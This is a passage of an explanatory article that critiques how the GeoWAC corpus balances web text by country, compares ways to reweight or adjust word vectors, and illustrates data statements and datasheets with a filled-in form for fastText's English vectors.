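Ireland has slightly more text than the United States, which has nearly 70 times as many people. Australia's share may reflect a shortage of usable text, since the corpus contains only 10 million Australian words. A shortage can't explain the American share, because Dunn and Adams publish a separate American corpus of 1,072 million words, more than twice what they used here.

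The Spanish corpus has the same problem. Spain, Cuba, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru each supply between 188 and 191 million words, or a little over 9% of the corpus, although Mexico has about eleven times as many people as Cuba. Argentina, with around 44 million people, isn't among the 17 countries in the published table, where the smallest share is 1.22%.

The printed procedure could hardly have produced these figures. Under it, countries that lose text all end up the same number of percentage points above their targets, as B and C did. Cuba and Mexico both seem to have lost text, because the separate country corpora contain 235 million words of Cuban Spanish and 746 million of Mexican. If both lost text and ended with equal shares, their targets must have been equal, but the population formula gives them different targets. The counts look more like the result of a cap of about 190 million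 words per country, although the paper doesn't mention one.

India supplies 39.04% of the outer-circle English text, Singapore 18.80% and Nigeria 8.34%. Singapore's share comes to about 63 words per person, and Nigeria's to less than one. A shortage of text may explain this gap, since Dunn and Adams acknowledge that they couldn't fully correct the imbalance for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

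GeoWAC is still far more geographically varied than the raw crawl. A random sample of the crawl's Spanish-language text would come almost entirely from Spain, according to Dunn and Adams. Researchers can use GeoWAC to keep one country from dominating, but they shouldn't describe it as proportional to population.

### French from Colombia, Spanish from Timor-Leste

Colombia supplies 4.58% of GeoWAC's French, about four times as much as Senegal, where French was the language of colonial government and schooling. This is probably because anyone in the world has been able to register a web address ending in .co, Colombia's country code, since 2010. By October 2020, 2.8 million .co names were registered, according to the *Member Profile* from ccNSO, an association of country-code registries.

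Dunn's list of excluded domain endings doesn't include Colombia's .co, and the effect shows in the later, cleaner version of the corpus that *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* describes. Its Colombian text includes 570 million words of Spanish, but also 201 million of French, 166 million of Indonesian, 111 million of Russian, 95 million of German, 78 million of Arabic and 61 million of Japanese. The paper lists only Spanish for Peru and Mexico.

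The error also affects the targets, because Dunn and Adams estimated each country's languages from the same text. Suppose half of 50 million Colombians are online and 10% of .co text is French (both shares are invented). The formula then counts 2.5 million French users in Colombia and reserves space for them in the French corpus.

Timor-Leste accounts for 3.26% of the Spanish in GeoWAC, or 66 million words. That is more than twice as much as Costa Rica, although Timor-Leste has well under two million people and its official languages are Tetum and Portuguese. Its .tl domains are also sold worldwide. One possible source of the Spanish is mex.tl, a free website builder. A user in Argentina reviewed it in Spanish on Website Planet, but one review isn't enough to tell how much of the text came from such sites. Each row of Dunn's corpus includes the page's URL, so anyone with the files could count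 the words from mex.tl.

Later cleaning didn't remove this text, and the 2024 version still has 66 million words of Spanish attributed to Timor-Leste. Dunn's check for unusual text can't catch it, because each country's model learns from that country's own pages. If most of this Spanish comes from Latin America, the model treats Latin American Spanish as normal for Timor-Leste.

A researcher can avoid much of this by checking whether the languages under each country's domain ending are plausible for that country. Ecuador, for example, has more Russian than Spanish in the 2024 corpus (150 million words against 97 million), and GeoWAC's Russian corpus includes over 60 million words attributed to Ecuador.

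### Did balancing change the vectors?

To test whether balancing matters, Dunn and Adams trained word2vec vectors on each GeoWAC corpus and compared them with public vectors from the CoNLL 2017 Shared Task, a language-processing competition. The public vectors were trained on web text without geographic balancing. Both sets had 100 numbers per word. For each of the 1,000 most common words, Dunn and Adams found the ten nearest neighbours in each set and calculated the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined.

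Most languages scored between 0.16 and 0.22. If a word shares *k* of its ten neighbours, the two lists contain 20 − *k* different words, so

J = k / (20 − k), and therefore k = 20J / (1 + J)

A score of 0.2 corresponds to 4/1.2, or about 3.3 shared neighbours, but the paper puts the average at two. Since the published scores are averages over 1,000 words, the true average could be somewhat below 3.3, but it would be as low as two only if every word shared either all ten neighbours or none.

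Dunn and Adams conclude that the vectors differ by more than normal training instability would explain. This is probably right, but the two sets of corpora also differ in source, cleaning and size. The CoNLL English corpus has 7.3 billion words and GeoWAC's inner-circle corpus has 2.0 billion. The languages that Dunn and Adams never balanced give an idea of how much these other differences matter:

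| Corpus | Trimmed by country? | Share from largest country | Jaccard score | Shared neighbours (of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, outer-circle | Yes | 39% | 0.214 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | Yes | 9% | 0.191 | 3.2 |
| English, inner-circle | Yes | 25% | 0.187 | 3.2 |
| French | Yes | 17% | 0.167 | 2.9 |
| Estonian | No | 99% | 0.188 | 3.2 |
| Latvian | No | 98% | 0.169 | 2.9 |
| Slovenian | No | 98% | 0.160 | 2.8 |

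The Estonian text comes almost entirely from Estonia and was not trimmed, yet its vectors differ from the CoNLL vectors as much as the balanced English and Spanish vectors do. The low scores therefore give almost no evidence about the effect of balancing.

Dunn and Adams also compared the corpora's word-frequency rankings. The CoNLL corpus correlated at 0.71 with inner-circle English and 0.61 with outer-circle English, which they take as a sign that the CoNLL text is mostly inner-circle. The neighbour scores are slight evidence against this, since the outer-circle vectors were closer to CoNLL's.

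They found a lower average correlation for languages spread over many countries (0.70) than for languages with 70% to 90% of their text from one country (0.75). This is consistent with balancing making the difference, but languages with more than 90% of their text from one country average about 0.71 in their table, even though balancing could have changed those corpora very little.

A fair test would train word vectors, with the same settings, on two samples of two billion Spanish words from Dunn's corpus, one drawn at random and the other balanced by country. Training on a second random sample would show how much the vectors differ by chance.

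### Weighting instead of discarding

Trimming throws away most of the text from well-covered countries. A researcher can keep it by giving each country's text a weight:

weight = target share / current share

In the invented three-country corpus, A's weight is 60/30 = 2, B's is 36/60 = 0.6 and C's is 4/10 = 0.4. With GloVe, the researcher would keep all 100 million words and multiply every count from a country's pages by that country's weight before adding the counts together in the table.

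Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the total of the squared weights. Here that gives 100²/143.2, so the weighted corpus is about as informative as 70 million equally weighted words. The trimmed corpus had 50 million. (The formula treats words as independent, which words on the same page aren't, so both figures are too optimistic.)

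The advantage disappears when a country has very little text. Suppose Nigeria supplies 0.5% of a corpus and its target is 20%. Its text then gets a weight of 40, and a single website with half of the Nigerian text would make up 10% of the weighted corpus. GloVe limits the effect of chance word pairs by giving a pair that occurs once about 3% of full weight. If that one occurrence is counted 40 times, the pair gets about 50%, so a typing error on a Nigerian page could noticeably move a vector.

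Neither trimming nor weighting balances individual words, so British text would still supply most of the occurrences of *queue*. A balanced corpus still produces an average, as in the earlier *football* example, and that average may match no one's usage.

### Reporting a range

Training separate vectors for each country avoids the averaging. If a test of the association between women and family gives 0.9 with American text, 0.6 with Nigerian text and 0.4 with Indian text (invented scores), the researcher can report a range of 0.4 to 0.9 and name the countries. Some of the spread will be due to chance, so each score needs a margin of error estimated from repeated samples.

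This requires several trainings instead of one, which takes little compute for word vectors, but it also requires enough text from each country. Dunn and Adams publish separate English corpora for nine countries, with 979 million words from India and 1,072 million from the United States. The nine include France, Russia and the Netherlands, but not Nigeria, Pakistan or the Philippines. GeoWAC's outer-circle corpus has 159 million words from Nigeria, enough to train vectors, though they would be noisier. The shared vectors with regional offsets that Kulkarni and colleagues used would help here.

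For an attitude study, a range is usually the best choice. Readers can see which countries it covers and which are missing, whereas a single balanced score looks as if it covers everyone.

### Adjusting finished vectors

When the original text is unavailable, as with GloVe's 2014 sets, a researcher may want to correct the finished vectors. Hovy and Purschke (2018), in *Capturing Regional Variation with Distributed Place Representations and Geographic Retrofitting*, adjusted vectors for cities, using a technique that others had developed for words. They collected 16.8 million anonymous posts from Jodel, a chat app that connects people within 10 km of each other, and trained a vector for each of 408 cities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They then moved cities in the same administrative region closer together:

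new vector of a city = α × its original vector + β × average of the new vectors of the other cities in its region

The numbers α and β set the weights of the text and the region, respectively. Suppose a region has two cities with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and α and β are both 0.5. Repeating the update until the vectors stop changing gives (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). The similarity of the two cities rises from 0 to 0.8, even though the corpus has no new text from either city.

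Hovy and Purschke grouped the German cities by their vectors and compared the groups with a map of German dialects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with 16 groups was 0.71 before the adjustment and 0.77 after. But placing each city in its official region, without using any text, scored 0.74. The boundaries on the dialect map also follow those official regions, so part of the gain comes from giving the program some of the answer.

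The method suits dialects, which tend to be similar in neighbouring towns. If used to study attitudes, it would assume what the study is supposed to find out, because moving Nigerian vectors towards Ghanaian ones makes the two countries look alike whether or not their people agree. The method also needs a separate vector for each place, which a pooled file doesn't contain.

Further training on text from known places adds real evidence of regional usage. *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2022) does this with language models that have already been trained. Croatian and Serbian differ in words such as *mlijeko* and *mleko* (milk). After the extra training, the names of Croatian cities had moved towards the *ije* spellings and those of Serbian cities towards the *e* spellings, as in real usage. This method requires somebody to collect the regional text. With word vectors,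 words that are rare in the new text would stay close to their old positions and keep the original writers' associations.

| Method | Main cost | If a group has little text | If a group has no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Loses most of the text | The balanced corpus must be small | No help |
| Weighting | Less precision | A few sites can dominate | No help |
| Separate vectors | Enough text needed for each country | Wide margins of error | No vectors for that group |
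| Moving vectors by region | Assumes that neighbours are alike | Borrows from neighbours | Replaces the group with its neighbours |
| Further training on regional text | New text needed | Helps if more text exists | Helps only with text from outside the crawl |

Reweighting a corpus cannot represent people whose writing it doesn't contain. People who write only in private messaging groups stay missing until someone collects their text with their permission or surveys them. Balancing by country also doesn't change the mix of writers within each country. Dunn warns in *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora* that some groups in every place are more likely than others to contribute. If graduates in Lagos wrote nearly all the Nigerian text, doubling its weight doubles their influence.

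### What data statements and datasheets ask for

Two standard forms help the makers of a corpus describe it. Bender and Friedman proposed one of them, the data statement, in 2018, specifically for language data. In it, the makers explain why they chose the text, which variety of the language it is in, and who wrote it, including the writers' age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social position. They also identify who labelled the text, if anyone did, and record when and where it was written, for which readers, and whether the writers edited their words.

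Gebru and colleagues (2021) published datasheets that the makers of any kind of dataset can fill in. The makers explain why they created the dataset, what it contains and what is missing, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who maintains it. They also say whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented, and for web text the answer is usually no. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people's writing is in training corpora without their consent or even their knowledge.

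Hovy and Purschke include a short data statement for their Jodel posts. They describe the language as mainly standard German, with a good deal of southern dialect and some French and Italian. The posts are spontaneous written chat about everyday topics, flirting and complaints. The app is anonymous, so they had no ages, but they infer from the many posts about college that most users were probably young. Giving this inference with its evidence is more useful than leaving age blank.

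People who build a web-crawl corpus can document which snapshot and software they used, what cut-offs they set, and how much text each step removed. They can estimate the mix of languages and web address endings, but they can't document the writers' age, gender or first language.

Even a complete account of a corpus's source leaves open whom the corpus can represent. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited the documentation of 16 datasets, mostly used to test AI systems. They distinguished between the people whose content went into a dataset and the people whom its results should represent. All 16 gave information about the first group, but none adequately specified the second. Word vectors need the same distinction, because "trained on Common Crawl" describes only a source, and a user still has to decide whether that source can represent Indians, Americans or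 anyone else.

Here is a combined form for fastText's English vectors from 2017, filled in from their documentation and from Common Crawl's statistics.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | General-purpose English word vectors |
| Source | Common Crawl, May 2017 |
| Size | 630 billion words (paper) or 600 billion tokens (download page) |
| When people wrote the text | By May 2017; earliest date unknown |
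| Variety of English | Unknown |
| Writers' countries | Unknown. About 31% of pages in the 2017 crawls had country-code endings, before filtering for English |
| Writers' age, gender and first language | Unknown |
| Writers' consent | No record of any. Site owners could block the crawler, but people writing on other people's sites could not |
| Type of text | Web pages of all kinds; proportions unknown |
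| Text removed | Pages not in English, "low quality" pages, duplicate sentences; amounts unknown |
| Quality filter | Unigram language model; reference text and cut-off unknown |
| Text by machines | Almost none from chatbots; amount of machine translation unknown |
| Whom the vectors can represent | The pooled writers of these pages; no particular country |

Rows are marked "unknown" for different reasons. Facebook's researchers may still have the cut-off for the quality filter, and could publish it. Nobody recorded the writers' ages, so no one can supply them now. An outsider can improve only the row on countries, by checking a sample of English pages from the May 2017 crawl by hand. That estimate would describe the pages before Facebook applied its quality filter.
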